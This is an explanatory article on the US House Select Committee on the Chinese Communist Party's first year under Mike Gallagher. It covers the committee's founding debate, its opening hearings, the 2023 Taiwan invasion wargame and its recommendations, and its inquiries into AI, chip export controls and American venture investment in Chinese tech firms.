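# The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in 2023: its founding year under Mike Gallagher

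## Setting up the committee and holding its first hearings

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (its full title refers to the "Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party") is an investigative panel of the US House of Representatives. The House created it on 10 January 2023, a week after Republicans took control, to study the economic, technological and military rivalry with China and to recommend policy. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican and former Marine intelligence officer, chaired it until April 2024. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was its first ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. According to The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, it was the only committee in that House devoted to a single country.

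The House does most of its work in standing committees, which are permanent. Each covers a field such as foreign affairs, taxation or the armed forces, and a bill normally has to get through one before the full House votes on it. A select committee is a temporary committee the House sets up for a particular purpose. It lapses at the end of each two-year Congress unless the next House creates it again.

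### The panel that failed and the task force that followed

Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader who became Speaker in January 2023, traced the idea for the committee to a trip he took to Normandy with Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker, for the 75th anniversary of D-Day. He said the two parties worked for nine months on a joint China panel and reached an agreement, but the Democrats pulled out the night before the launch, after The Washington Post had interviewed the intended members. McCarthy told this story in the floor debate on the new committee, printed in the Congressional Record as *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States* (2023). Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, who managed the debate for the Democrats, did not dispute it.

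The Republicans went ahead alone in 2020 with a China Task Force under Michael McCaul of Texas. Its report made more than 400 recommendations, and Tom Cole, who opened the 2023 debate for the Republicans, said many of them were bipartisan. But a party task force has no subpoena power and no formal status under House rules, and Cole presented the select committee as the next logical step.

By then American technology policy had already become stricter. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, and the Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need such a licence. In October 2022 the Biden administration went well beyond listing individual firms and restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.

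### What House Resolution 11 allowed

The U.S. House of Representatives created the committee through *H. Res. 11* (2023). The resolution let the Speaker choose the chair and appoint up to 16 members, including at most seven after consulting the minority leader. The Speaker and the minority leader were also nonvoting members.

The most important clause gave the committee "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution". Its sole authority was to investigate and submit policy recommendations on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP)'s economic, technological and security progress and its competition with the United States. It could hold public hearings.

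Within those limits, the resolution gave the committee the general powers of a standing committee, which under House rules include subpoenaing witnesses and documents. The committee could also study the sources and methods of the intelligence agencies, a subject the House otherwise reserves for its Intelligence Committee. Membership did not count against the cap on how many committees a representative may join, so members of Armed Services or Foreign Affairs could join without giving up those seats. Federal agencies could lend the committee staff without charge.

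The committee had to send all its policy recommendations to the relevant standing committees by 31 December 2023, which left less than a year to hire staff, hold hearings and agree on what to recommend. Any legislative proposal had to reach a standing committee within 30 days of its adoption. The committee had to submit all its reports to the House by 31 December 2024. The reports had to be public and unclassified, though they could carry a classified annex or one restricted to law enforcement.

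The committee grew almost immediately. On 31 January the House agreed by unanimous consent to raise the limit to 24 members, with up to 11 from the minority. The Congressional Record lists the resolution as *Providing for a Certain Total Number of Members on Certain Select Committees* (2023). The committee ended up with 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. This raised the minority's share only slightly, from 44 to 46 per cent, and the same resolution resized three other panels, so the change does not look like a special concession on China.

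### The debate and the vote

Gallagher argued that the CCP was a harder test for American diplomacy than the Soviet Union had been, because the American economy was entangled with China's as it had never been with the Soviet one. He emphasized harm inside the United States, including stolen intellectual property, intimidation of Chinese students at American universities, and the Chinese chemicals that traffickers use to make fentanyl. He said the committee would expose these harms and work with "the committees of jurisdiction" on remedies. McCarthy used most of his speech to make promises about the committee's conduct. He wanted serious legislators and no one who joined to go viral, and he hoped for a single report instead of rival majority and minority ones. He told McGovern to come to him if the committee strayed.

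McGovern voted for the committee but set out conditions. He had chaired the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, an older body that monitors human rights there, and he credited its results to bipartisan work and nonpartisan staff. He said the new committee should avoid the racist language that Donald Trump had used about Covid-19 and should not turn first to military solutions. He doubted that studying China alone made analytical sense, since other regions posed economic and technological problems too. He also objected to Gallagher's pairing of human rights with "ideological competition", because the CCP itself presents human rights as a Western ideology.

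Judy Chu of California, who chaired the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus, accepted that there were legitimate concerns about the Chinese government but warned that careless talk about them harms Asian Americans. She blamed Trump's phrase "China virus" for 11,500 hate crimes, and she recalled Vincent Chin, whom two laid-off autoworkers beat to death in Detroit in the 1980s, when the economic rival was Japan. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents an Asian-majority district in California, saw the same killing as a reason to support the committee. He said lost factory jobs had fed that hatred, so a committee that helped bring production home would reduce it. He was also reassured that the committee's name refers to the ruling party rather than to China or the state the party runs, the People's Republic of China (PRC).

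Mark Takano of California voted no. He suspected the Republicans' motives and questioned why the existing committees could not do the work. Hank Johnson of Georgia raised the same objections more bluntly and added that McCarthy had conceded the committee to the far right during his long fight to become Speaker that month. Roll Call noted in *House finds bipartisan agreement on a China-focused committee* that McCarthy had announced the plan in early December. That was well before the balloting began, which counts against Johnson's claim about a concession.

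The resolution passed by 365 votes to 65. Goddard (2023), in *House Democrats Back New Select Committee on China*, counted 146 Democrats in favour, and the roll call in the Congressional Record (2023) shows that all 65 noes came from Democrats. Minutes later the House approved a second investigative panel, on the "weaponization" of the federal government, by 221 to 211 with no Democratic support. The difference is a fair measure of how far McCarthy's assurances, and the subject itself, had persuaded Democrats. Some of the opposition was also weak, and Shontel Brown of Ohio, who voted against the China committee, later sat on it.

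### Could the standing committees have done it?

Takano's objection was reasonable, and the select committee's first day of hearings illustrated it. On 28 February 2023, hours before Gallagher opened his evening session on the threat from the CCP, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held its own full committee hearing on what McCaul, by then its chairman, called a generational threat, according to its *Chairman McCaul Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* (2023).

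The argument has returned because the committee has to be re-created. The House did so in January 2025, and the Speaker then made new appointments, according to the Congressional Record's *Appointment of Members to the Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2025). After the Democrats won the House in November 2026, some of their members on the Foreign Affairs Committee began pressing to take over the select committee's work. Among them is Gregory Meeks of New York, who voted against the select committee in 2023 and now expects to chair Foreign Affairs. He says his committee is ready to oversee the administration's China policy, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk in *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026). He has already questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, behind closed doors and promised to continue the inquiry, as ABC News reported in *‘This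 is only the beginning’* (2026).

Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Joe Biden's White House, and Michael Wessel, a public affairs consultant, published the fullest reply in November 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*. They concede that the committee has no jurisdiction, that it overlaps with Foreign Affairs and Armed Services, and that two China commissions already exist. But they argue that each standing committee sees only the part of China policy in its own field, while the select committee can look at the whole. It is also the only China body in the legislative branch made up entirely of members of Congress.

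Doshi and Wessel also argue that because the committee did not have to draft bills, it was able to give others a head start. Their examples are restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology, the customs exemption for small packages, and the BIOSECURE Act, a measure against Chinese biotechnology firms. They would keep the committee but change its name and mandate. The new mandate would cover American economic renewal, protection from a second wave of subsidised Chinese exports, human rights, alliances, and cooperation with Beijing on problems such as AI and climate change.

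John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who succeeded Gallagher, wants less change. In a 9 November statement (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026), he based his case for renewal on the committee's bipartisan record and what he called the "high-stakes technology competition in AI".

Meeks has a strong claim that a second investigator is redundant on chips, because export controls fall within the Foreign Affairs Committee's jurisdiction. His claim is weaker on investment rules, tariffs and military procurement, which belong to other committees. A Foreign Affairs chairman who took over the China work would have no more power over those than Gallagher had. The new House will decide the matter in January 2027.

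### The evening of 28 February

Gallagher held the first hearing at seven in the evening. It began with a video that he and Krishnamoorthi had prepared together. The House Select Committee on the CCP's official transcript, *The Chinese Communist Party’s Threat to America* (2023), mentions the video but omits its words. Rev's *Republican-Led House Committee on China Holds First Hearing Transcript* includes part of them. The narrators described mass detention, torture and forced sterilisation of Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people of the Xinjiang region. They also described censorship and the Covid lockdowns, when, they said, the party took the AI-based methods of control it had perfected in Xinjiang and extended them to the rest of China. The video ended with the man who protested alone on a bridge in Beijing in 2022.

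In his opening statement, Gallagher called the competition with the Chinese Communist Party "an existential struggle over what life will look like in the 21st century". He said the party had found friends on Wall Street, on K Street (the center of Washington lobbying), among executives of the largest companies and in the public health community who were "ready and willing to oppose our efforts to push back". The list was unusual for a Republican chairman, and it anticipated the committee's investigations that summer.

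Krishnamoorthi set out three themes. He said the committee must protect American values and interests. It should also help Americans "up our game" through investment in new technologies and workers, sturdier supply chains and a better legal immigration system. Finally, it must stay bipartisan and avoid anti-Chinese or anti-Asian stereotyping, because the CCP wanted Americans to be "fractious, partisan, and prejudiced". He called remarks that questioned the loyalty of Asian American members of Congress completely unacceptable. He also said he wanted no war with the PRC, cold or hot, a view his chairman did not share.

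Four witnesses testified:

- Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser under Trump, played a film that set quotations from Xi Jinping and from military textbooks against three "myths": that the CCP is communist in name only, that it does not want to spread its model, and that it does not see itself in a zero-sum contest with democracies.
- H.R. McMaster, a retired general and Trump's former national security adviser, said that American executives, academics and officials had clung to the belief that a richer China would liberalise, and had financed the loss of their own country's advantages.
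- Tong Yi had interpreted for the dissident Wei Jingsheng in the 1990s. Police arrested them both after a meeting with an American official, and she was in a detention cell when she heard over a loudspeaker that President Clinton had separated trade from human rights. The authorities sent her to a labour camp and, when she protested about the conditions, had other inmates beat her. The beatings were terrible for two nights and then eased. Later she smuggled out a note to her mother, and the publicity abroad that followed improved her treatment.
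- Scott Paul, president of the Alliance for American Manufacturing, spoke about closed factories and subsidised Chinese competitors. He recommended that the government screen American companies' investments in China, according to a summary by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA's *House Committee on the CCP* (2023).

Tong Yi's testimony was the least partisan of the evening. She blamed George H.W. Bush for undermining sanctions after the Tiananmen massacre and Bill Clinton for putting business first. She also said that Wall Street's passive funds were putting ordinary Americans' retirement savings at the CCP's disposal.

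Two protesters interrupted McMaster, one calling for cooperation with China. Gallagher told one that his sign was upside down. McMaster said the outbursts showed the effect of the United Front Work Department, the party's agency for influence abroad. He offered no evidence for this, and it was the kind of leap Chu and McGovern had feared, attributing disagreement with a policy to Beijing's influence. Paul responded better, saying that the protesters had every right to speak and would have had no such right in China.

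The committee held a second evening hearing on 23 March, about the persecution of the Uyghurs. Gulbahar Haitiwaji, a survivor of the detention camps, and Qelbinur Sidik, whom the authorities had forced to teach in them, testified about what they had seen.

### Aiming at Beijing

Gallagher mostly avoided using the committee against President Joe Biden, although a House majority usually uses its investigative committees against a president of the other party. *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?*, a long ChinaFile assessment from June 2024, reported that the hearings and investigations focused more on China's actions than on the administration's failings. This choice followed from House Resolution 11, which gave the committee no power to write law. The committee depended on other committees to take up its ideas, and they were more likely to do so when both parties had signed them.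 Democrats could sign findings about forced labour in Xinjiang much more easily than findings about Biden.

ChinaFile's reporting suggests that the gain was considerable. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi often spoke in lockstep, and the White House and State Department shaped policies, including investment restrictions, with the committee in mind. Companies that had long argued for calm relations with Beijing were now on the defensive, with neither party to protect them. One business representative compared the committee's attention to the "eye of Sauron". James Mann, a historian of American policy toward China, credited the committee with breaking Congress's habit of either attacking the administration in office or defending engagement.

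Some of this would have happened without the committee. Trump had begun the trade war years before, Biden had kept his tariffs, and ChinaFile cites a Pew survey in which more than three quarters of Americans viewed China unfavourably for the fifth year running. Washington was already moving in the direction the committee pushed, so the committee's own effect is hard to isolate.

### The charge of threat inflation

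When the parties agree, their premise can also go unquestioned. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell who had spent a year at the State Department, told ChinaFile that the committee had "supercharged" anti-China measures in Congress and in the states. She saw it as the most prominent example of a habit of treating China as America's greatest threat without weighing the downsides. She pointed out that the United States needs to talk to Beijing to avoid a war over Taiwan and needs Chinese help to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients.

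In *Democrats Have a Chance to Offer a Smarter China Policy*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Blade-Smith (2026) went further and accused the committee of enforcing a "neo-McCarthyite" orthodoxy. He had a personal grievance, because Columbia University, where he was a graduate student, had cancelled his exchange trip to China after the committee demanded it. His specific complaint was that the committee, which had no lawmaking or regulatory power, was getting universities to end exchanges simply by frightening them, and that it had described Chinese students as a "Trojan horse". He argued that suspicion on that scale feeds anti-Asian racism.

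These cases date from Moolenaar's chairmanship. In the first hearing, both leaders were careful to distinguish the party from the Chinese people, and McMaster's aside was the exception. But that distinction is easier to maintain in an opening statement than in a letter to a university about its Chinese students, and later events have supported Chu's warning on this point.

Gallagher never accepted that he was exaggerating. *GOP pick to lead House China committee* (Harris, 2023) reported that he was already promising to win a "new Cold War" on the day of the vote. He gave his fullest answer in April 2024, in a Foreign Affairs essay written with Pottinger, his witness from the first hearing. According to ChinaFile, he argued that the United States must admit it is in a cold war, because only then will it find the money and policies to deter Beijing and avoid a hot one. He also argued that high-level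 talks risk becoming a substitute for results. He and Pottinger wanted an extra $20 billion a year for five years for deterrence in the Taiwan Strait alone.

Both sides say they are preventing a war. Weiss thinks the danger is too little contact with Beijing, while Gallagher thinks Beijing doesn't fear Washington enough. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and the committee's most regular dissenter, explained the disagreement to ChinaFile. Some of his colleagues believed that war was likely and could come soon, he said, and a person who believes that ends up "at a very different place, in terms of posture". In April 2023 the committee had simulated such a war in a wargame over Taiwan.

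## The Taiwan wargame and the recommendations that followed

The committee played its wargame on the evening of 19 April 2023, in the House Ways and Means Committee's room on Capitol Hill. It was a tabletop exercise, using maps, markers and discussion, about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China claims the self-governing island, although the Chinese Communist Party has never ruled it. The United States does not formally recognise Taiwan's government but is its most important supplier of weapons.

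The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, designed and ran the game using unclassified information. The committee members formed the Blue team and played the National Security Council advising an American president in 2027. Two CNAS defence experts formed the Red team and played the Chinese leadership. Mike Holmes, a retired general, played the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

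*Bad Blood*, the designers' statement to the committee a week later, explains how the game worked (Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick, 2023). Blue chose from a short list of military and economic strategies. CNAS then calculated the outcome of the fighting with deterministic models, in which the same choices always produce the same losses, and the economic damage with a simple model that included chance. In about two hours, the players completed two moves, each covering three days of war. The designers set the game in 2027 so that they could project both sides' weapons realistically, and they stressed that they were not predicting an attack that year.

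The economic part was Krishnamoorthi's idea. *House China committee will war game an invasion of Taiwan* (Chalfant, 2023), published before the game, said that Blue could impose sanctions and export controls and Red could respond with export bans. Gallagher wanted American business to take notice. In opening remarks released by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023), he said a financial executive had recently told him that the chance of a conflict over Taiwan was "near-zero". Gallagher thought this view verged on a dereliction of fiduciary duty.

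### Six days of war

The accounts differ on how the war began. Knickmeyer (2023), who watched the game for the Associated Press, reported in *Lawmakers war-game conflict with China, hoping to deter one* that it started with opposition lawmakers in Taiwan talking about independence. Stallard (2023), in *US Congress goes to “war” over Taiwan*, wrote that the trigger was intelligence that Taiwan's president was about to declare independence. The designers mentioned only a political crisis, after which Beijing demanded immediate talks on unification and Taipei refused. China then massed an invasion force, brought in blood supplies for its wounded and imposed a de facto blockade.

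Members first looked for a diplomatic solution, and Gallagher said it wasn't clear to him that they had exhausted their options. When they asked how to reach China's leaders, the organisers told them that Beijing tends not to answer hotline calls. Members tried to send messages through American executives in China, but Beijing then seized their companies' operations. Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether targets in China lay near cities of millions of people. Another member asked what the harshest sanctions would do, and the organisers said they would be catastrophic for both economies. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked who would tell the president that Americans had to give up their iPhones.

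In the first move, China fired missiles at Taiwan and at American bases as far away as Okinawa and Guam, then began landing troops by sea and air. Blue attacked the invasion fleet with aircraft, ground forces and submarines it had spread across the region and bombers it had kept at distant bases. It also sanctioned several Chinese state-owned banks. China sold its US Treasury bonds to unsettle the markets and stopped exporting consumer electronics to the United States. After three days, China had more than 30,000 troops on the island.

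In the second move Blue kept to its military plan and increased the financial pressure. China continued the invasion and banned exports of explosive materials used in American weapons. By the sixth day, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Congress Simulates Attack on Taiwan by Chinese Communist Party* (2023), the United States had cut Chinese banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, and global trade had stopped. Neither side had won. The three main accounts give different versions of the result:

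| | Pettyjohn and colleagues (designers) | House Select Committee on the CCP | Knickmeyer (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ships lost | Over 100 surface ships and 15 submarines | 80 in the strait | No figure |
| Chinese troops landed | About 50,000 | 80,000 | No figure |
| American losses | Over 90 aircraft, two submarines and two amphibious ships; a carrier damaged | No figure | Hundreds, possibly thousands, of troops in the first fighting |
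| Long-range missiles | Anti-ship missiles gone in three days; land-attack missiles would have lasted 10 to 14 | Almost all used within a week | Longest-range missiles gone |
| Allies | Japanese fighters flew alongside American ones | Many hesitated to join sanctions | Stayed out, leaving the US almost alone |

The ship counts may be compatible, since the committee counted only ships in the strait. The troop figures conflict, and the designers' number is safer to use because they ran the model. They also reported that China lost over 40,000 troops in the landings and ground combat, which the committee left out. The disagreement about allies matters more. If Japan was flying combat missions, the United States was not fighting almost alone, and the narrower problem was that allies would help defend Taiwan but balked at sanctions.

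Members came away from the wargame most worried about supplies. Ukraine's supporters can send it weapons over land, but Taiwan is an island, and a source close to the committee said in The Hill's *‘Resupply is not an option’* that nothing more would get through once the fighting began. Taiwan would therefore need its weapons in advance, but it was still waiting for $19 billion worth that Washington had agreed to sell it. Gallagher called this backlog an embarrassment. He also wanted American factories to make far more long-range anti-ship missiles and allies to agree on sanctions before any fighting started. Becca Wasser, who played a Chinese official, told members that Washington and Beijing needed working lines of communication in peacetime.

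### How much one evening can show

The designers were more careful about these lessons than the politicians. They wrote that such exercises are not meant to predict, that they had run this one only once, and that its results were preliminary. They made firm recommendations only where other games and studies had reached similar conclusions. Those recommendations covered the missile shortage, the value of bombers and submarines, and the need to disperse and protect bases. They thought the lessons about economic warfare and a long war needed more research before Congress acted on them.

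The designers had also assumed that by 2027 the Pentagon would have bought the munitions and base defences it needed, which it had not yet done. This assumption favoured Blue, and they considered the draw a good result for the American side compared with other games. Gallagher later told the committee that the game had ended with the runways on Guam destroyed and dozens of F-35s "vaporized". But the report the committee adopted that same morning said the Chinese strikes had limited effects because of the improvements assumed in the game.

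The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published the results of a better test in January 2023. It played its invasion game 24 times with varied assumptions to see which results held up. According to Chalfant, it found that the United States and Taiwan could defeat an invasion, but with enormous losses on all sides. The committee played its game only once, so its results cannot show, for example, whether milder sanctions would have kept the support of more allies.

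In Defense News' *China committee wants Congress to establish a Taiwan weapons stockpile* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, pointed to other gaps in wargames. Unclassified games leave out secret capabilities and model public will badly, which is partly why earlier games did not foresee how the war in Ukraine would go. She added that defence analysts already knew about the munitions shortage. Still, she considered wargames "extremely compelling" for people who had never thought about the problem. That is the best argument for the evening's game, which taught the committee's 24 members what specialists already believed and gave them a shared experience to argue from.

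A later simulation supported the wargame's lesson about missiles. CSIS ran it for the committee in November 2024, and critical munitions ran out in days and took nearly two years to replace.

### Deterrence or provocation

Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, told Knickmeyer that the wargame was meant to embolden "separatists" in Taiwan and would fuel tensions. In the state-run Global Times' *House select committee on China pushes war game over Taiwan* (2023), a commentator said the game assumed that the United States would fight for Taiwan, although Washington has deliberately never said whether it would. He argued that sending long-range missiles to the island would provoke a war, and that the committee also wanted to scare American investors away from China.

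He had a point about the assumption, because the members were instructed to defend Taiwan. He was also partly right about investors, since Gallagher openly wanted companies to rethink their dependence on China. The committee said it was trying to prevent a war. Gallagher said before the game that the evening was "not about a desire for war", and in May he responded to commentators who found the public exercise too provocative by arguing that visible preparation deters aggression.

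The game could not test whether arming Taiwan in earlier years would have made Beijing more cautious or more desperate, because it started on the brink of an invasion, when deterrence had already failed. The case for deterrence may well be right, but it rests on other evidence.

### *Ten for Taiwan*

The committee turned the lessons into recommendations in five weeks. It held a closed roundtable with outside experts on 26 April and a classified briefing with the commander of the Pacific Fleet, Admiral Samuel Paparo, on 11 May. Staff from both parties negotiated the text until 6 p.m. on 23 May. The committee adopted it the next morning, together with a report on the Uyghurs, in a 21-minute meeting.

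The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Ten for Taiwan* (2023) has ten recommendations. The main ones asked Congress and the Pentagon to:

- sign contracts of up to five years for long-range missiles and torpedoes, so that manufacturers would expand production;
- plan sanctions and diplomatic penalties with allies in advance;
- deliver the weapons Taiwan had already bought, and give it grants to buy more;
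- train with Taiwan's forces and set up a combined planning group with them;
- create a standing headquarters to command American forces in a Pacific crisis;
- protect American bases in the region, and strengthen cyber defences in Taiwan and at American ports;
- store American weapons in Taiwan, as the United States already does in Israel.

Only four of the ten findings cite the wargame. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat who also sat on Armed Services, said all ten recommendations were familiar to him from that committee. The game probably did more to win support for these ideas than to produce them.

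The committee adopted the recommendations by voice vote, and Defense News reported that Andy Kim was the only member to vote no. He supported several of them but objected, in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Business Meeting* (2023), that nine of the ten dealt with security, when the select committee's advantage was that it could look across every field. He wanted more on economic and diplomatic deterrence, and he wanted to hear from the State Department first. Gallagher replied that he had invited the department and it had not yet accepted.

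Moulton agreed that the other kinds of deterrence needed work but said the military proposals could not wait, because the annual defence bill was about to go through committee. The panel could not pass laws itself, so that bill was the obvious way to get its proposals into law. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, argued that military strength makes diplomacy more effective.

Kim's argument about balance was the stronger one. Knickmeyer had reported that the game's most glaring weaknesses were in diplomacy and nonmilitary planning. In the committee's defence, the designers had warned that their economic findings were not ready to become policy. There was also less need to rush than it seemed, because Republican leaders had just postponed the defence bill over the debt ceiling.

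### What became law, and what became of the backlog

In July 2023, the House passed its version of the defence bill, which included many of the proposals but weakened some of them. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House passes NDAA to counter CCP aggression, includes key select committee recommendations* (2023), the bill replaced the proposed combined planning group with a study of whether to set one up, and the proposed crisis headquarters with a report on what it would require.

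The committee's *Ten More for Taiwan* listed what Congress had enacted by December 2025, including multiyear missile purchases, closer defence cooperation and joint work on military cybersecurity. Congress had also called on the Treasury and State Departments to consult European governments about sanctions, and had created new channels of military aid to Taiwan. The committee had reason to judge its own work generously, but it also acknowledged gaps. It was still asking the Pentagon to carry out the training programme that Congress had ordered in the defence act for 2023, and Congress to pass a bill preparing sanctions. A bill to end double taxation between the United States and Taiwan had passed the House by 423 votes to 1 and was waiting in the Senate.

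The backlog is the clearest failure. In October 2023 Gallagher wrote to the Navy about "alarming delays" (Reuters, 2023). *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026) puts the total at $30.16 billion, up from $19 billion three years earlier. That total includes much of an $11 billion package that Donald Trump approved only in December 2025, and it counts an $8 billion order for 66 F-16 fighters in full, although the first two arrived in October 2026. Taiwan's defence ministry regards only three of its purchases as delayed. But the system that best fits the committee's advice, a coastal battery of Harpoon anti-ship missiles, went to Congress for review in October 2020, and Taiwan expects the first batch of missiles only by the end of 2026.

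A further $14 billion package has waited months for Trump's approval, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). The munitions shortage that worried members in 2023 has become a reason to hold back weapons from Taiwan. In May 2026 the acting Navy secretary told senators that sales were on pause to make sure the United States had enough munitions for its operation against Iran, as FOX 4's *US still planning on $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, officials say* reported. Beijing has also pressed Trump to stop the sales.

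### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan makes more than 60 per cent of the world's semiconductors, according to Knickmeyer, so a blockade would cause harm far beyond the island. *Ten for Taiwan* put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at 92 per cent. The committee warned that a war would devastate the world's chip supply and leave Americans unable to innovate in technologies such as artificial intelligence.

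Chips played a much smaller part in the game itself. In the second move, China banned exports of its older, simpler "legacy" chips to the United States. News 9 (2023) reported that members had also played through Chinese attacks on Taiwanese chipmakers, but the designers described no such attacks. An expert from the Semiconductor Industry Association spoke at the roundtable a week later, yet none of the ten recommendations was about protecting Taiwan's chip factories or building replacements elsewhere. In 2025 the committee welcomed a plan by TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, to invest $165 billion in the United States.

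## Investigating AI, chips and American investment

The Taiwan wargame had dealt mostly with weapons. From May 2023, the committee focused on the technology behind such weapons and on whether American chips, money and expertise were helping China develop it.

On 17 May, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, became the first witness to speak at length about AI. He had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress. He called AI a "foundational technology" because it improves work in every other science (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Leveling the Playing Field*, hearing transcript, 2023). He said the United States was ahead and credited the limits that the Trump and Biden administrations had put on hardware exports.

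Schmidt wanted such limits to stay narrow. When Moolenaar asked about banning Chinese-made equipment from American laboratories and hospitals, he recommended "a small piece of land with a really big fence around it". The technologies he said America must not lose were AI, chips, 5G, biotechnology, quantum computing, energy storage and smart manufacturing. He told Andy Kim that separating the two economies beyond these areas would only make ordinary goods more expensive.

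Robert Lighthizer, Trump's former trade representative, sat beside him and asked for much more. He wanted tariffs high enough to balance trade with China, wider export controls and severe limits on American investment there. He argued that China has no private companies in the American sense, because party cells inside them check their decisions. If he was right, a rule that distinguishes between Chinese companies would have little point. Gallagher returned to this argument in July.

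### One company at a time, or the whole country

On 20 July the committee questioned officials from the Defense, State and Commerce Departments. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, said her department's effort to keep American technology from strengthening China's military now centred on advanced chips and the equipment to make them, The Washington Times (2023) reported. In his prepared text, *Chairman Gallagher Opening Remarks* (2023), Gallagher praised the October 2022 chip rules as "historic" and credited the administration with bringing Japan and the Netherlands into line with them.

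He complained that little had followed. He asked the officials to ban technology exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, a step the administration had reportedly been considering for a year. Huawei was already on the Entity List, but Commerce had granted licences to some of its suppliers. He said new controls were stuck in "interagency purgatory", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for More China, Huawei Controls* (2023).

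Six days later, at a hearing on critical technologies, Gallagher questioned the list itself. He called the approach "whack-a-mole" and asked William Evanina, a former head of American counterintelligence, whether it was time to restrict certain technologies for all of China, even when the buyer claimed to be private. He based this on military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the military. If any company may have to hand over what it buys, a licence officer cannot rule out military use by checking the buyer.

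Evanina agreed with the premise, saying that in a decade of intelligence work he had not seen a Chinese company free of the party's ownership or influence. But he did not endorse the conclusion. He said it was "not just as easy" as blacklisting one thing or another, and that officials had to understand what the party intended for each industry (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commanding Heights*, transcript, 2023).

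The October 2022 rules already covered all of China for the most advanced chips, so Gallagher was in effect asking to extend that model to other technologies. The case for this is good where American suppliers have no foreign rivals, but otherwise the Chinese buyer can go elsewhere, and the American company loses the sale without keeping the technology from China.

### Lidar and the risk of speeding up a substitute

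Krishnamoorthi showed a chart based on a Chinese newspaper's list of 35 "chokepoint" technologies, for which China depended on foreigners. The leading companies in 25 of them were American. He asked Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, who had advised Biden's White House on technology, what it would take to control lidar, a technology on the list that was still uncontrolled. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light and help self-driving vehicles navigate.

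Gorman replied that the newspaper had identified lidar as a chokepoint in about 2018, when American companies came close to dominating the market. By 2023 Chinese companies were making it, and China was also seeking partners in Israel. She said that if Washington restricts something China can already get, it risks opening a gap in the market for Chinese suppliers and encouraging "leapfrog innovation", in which they skip the restricted generation of a technology and develop the next. The original list had named solid-state lidar as the likely next step, which she said China was now taking.

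Her answer also undercut the chart, which used a five-year-old list to show current American strength. In May, Krishnamoorthi had cited an Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranking that put China ahead in 37 of 44 technologies. The two can both be right, since the ranking measures influential research papers and the chart counted leading companies. But the committee lacked a sound basis for choosing which technologies to control when its evidence could show America either far ahead or far behind.

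Gorman proposed a government analysis centre that would combine public and classified information, continually look for chokepoints and estimate what each control would cost the American economy. Without one, she said, the government was "flying blind". Josh Wolfe, co-founder of the venture capital firm Lux Capital, said the United States could slow China's access to many of these technologies but could not stop it.

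### AI and surveillance

Krishnamoorthi's main concern was how the party uses AI at home. He showed an image of a Chinese company's facial recognition software identifying Beijing residents, and said the state ran such software on hundreds of millions of cameras. China was selling similar systems to authoritarian governments in Africa and South America. Gorman agreed that the technology was "propping up autocrats worldwide".

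He then asked who had paid for it. As part of his answer, he cited Intellifusion, an AI company that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List for its part in the surveillance of Uyghurs. He displayed a photograph of an award the company had won for security work in Xinjiang. Intellifusion's investors included Walden International, a San Francisco venture capital firm.

Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi had written to Walden on the committee's behalf the week before, on 18 July, and to GGV Capital, GSR Ventures and Qualcomm Ventures, the investment arm of the American chip company. They asked each firm to list every Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing company it had funded, with the date and amount of each investment and the risks it had identified, according to Caixin's *U.S. Lawmakers Demand Venture Capital Firms Provide Details of China Tech Investments* (2023). The firms had until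 1 August to answer. The letters alleged that such investments contributed directly to human rights abuses and to China's military modernisation, as Inquirer's *Congressional panel probes US firms’ investments in China* reported.

The evidence in the letters, which the law firm Foley & Lardner summarised for its clients, varied in strength. Intellifusion was a serious example because the American government had made a finding against the company. The committee noted that at least 39 per cent of Walden's AI investments were in Chinese companies. The case against Qualcomm Ventures included its stake in Zongmu, a self-driving vehicle company in an industrial park whose stated aims included "military-civilian integration". Zongmu's location there was a reason to ask questions, but it proved little about what the company did.

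None of this was necessarily illegal, since an American fund could still own part of a company on the Entity List. The committee argued that this made no sense, especially because venture capitalists provide technical insight and know-how as well as money, as Wolfe confirmed under questioning. He judged earlier investors less harshly than the committee did. He thought that people who had invested a decade earlier had reasonably expected a richer China to become freer, and were now stuck with stakes they could not easily sell. But he said that anyone making new investments was making "a massive mistake".

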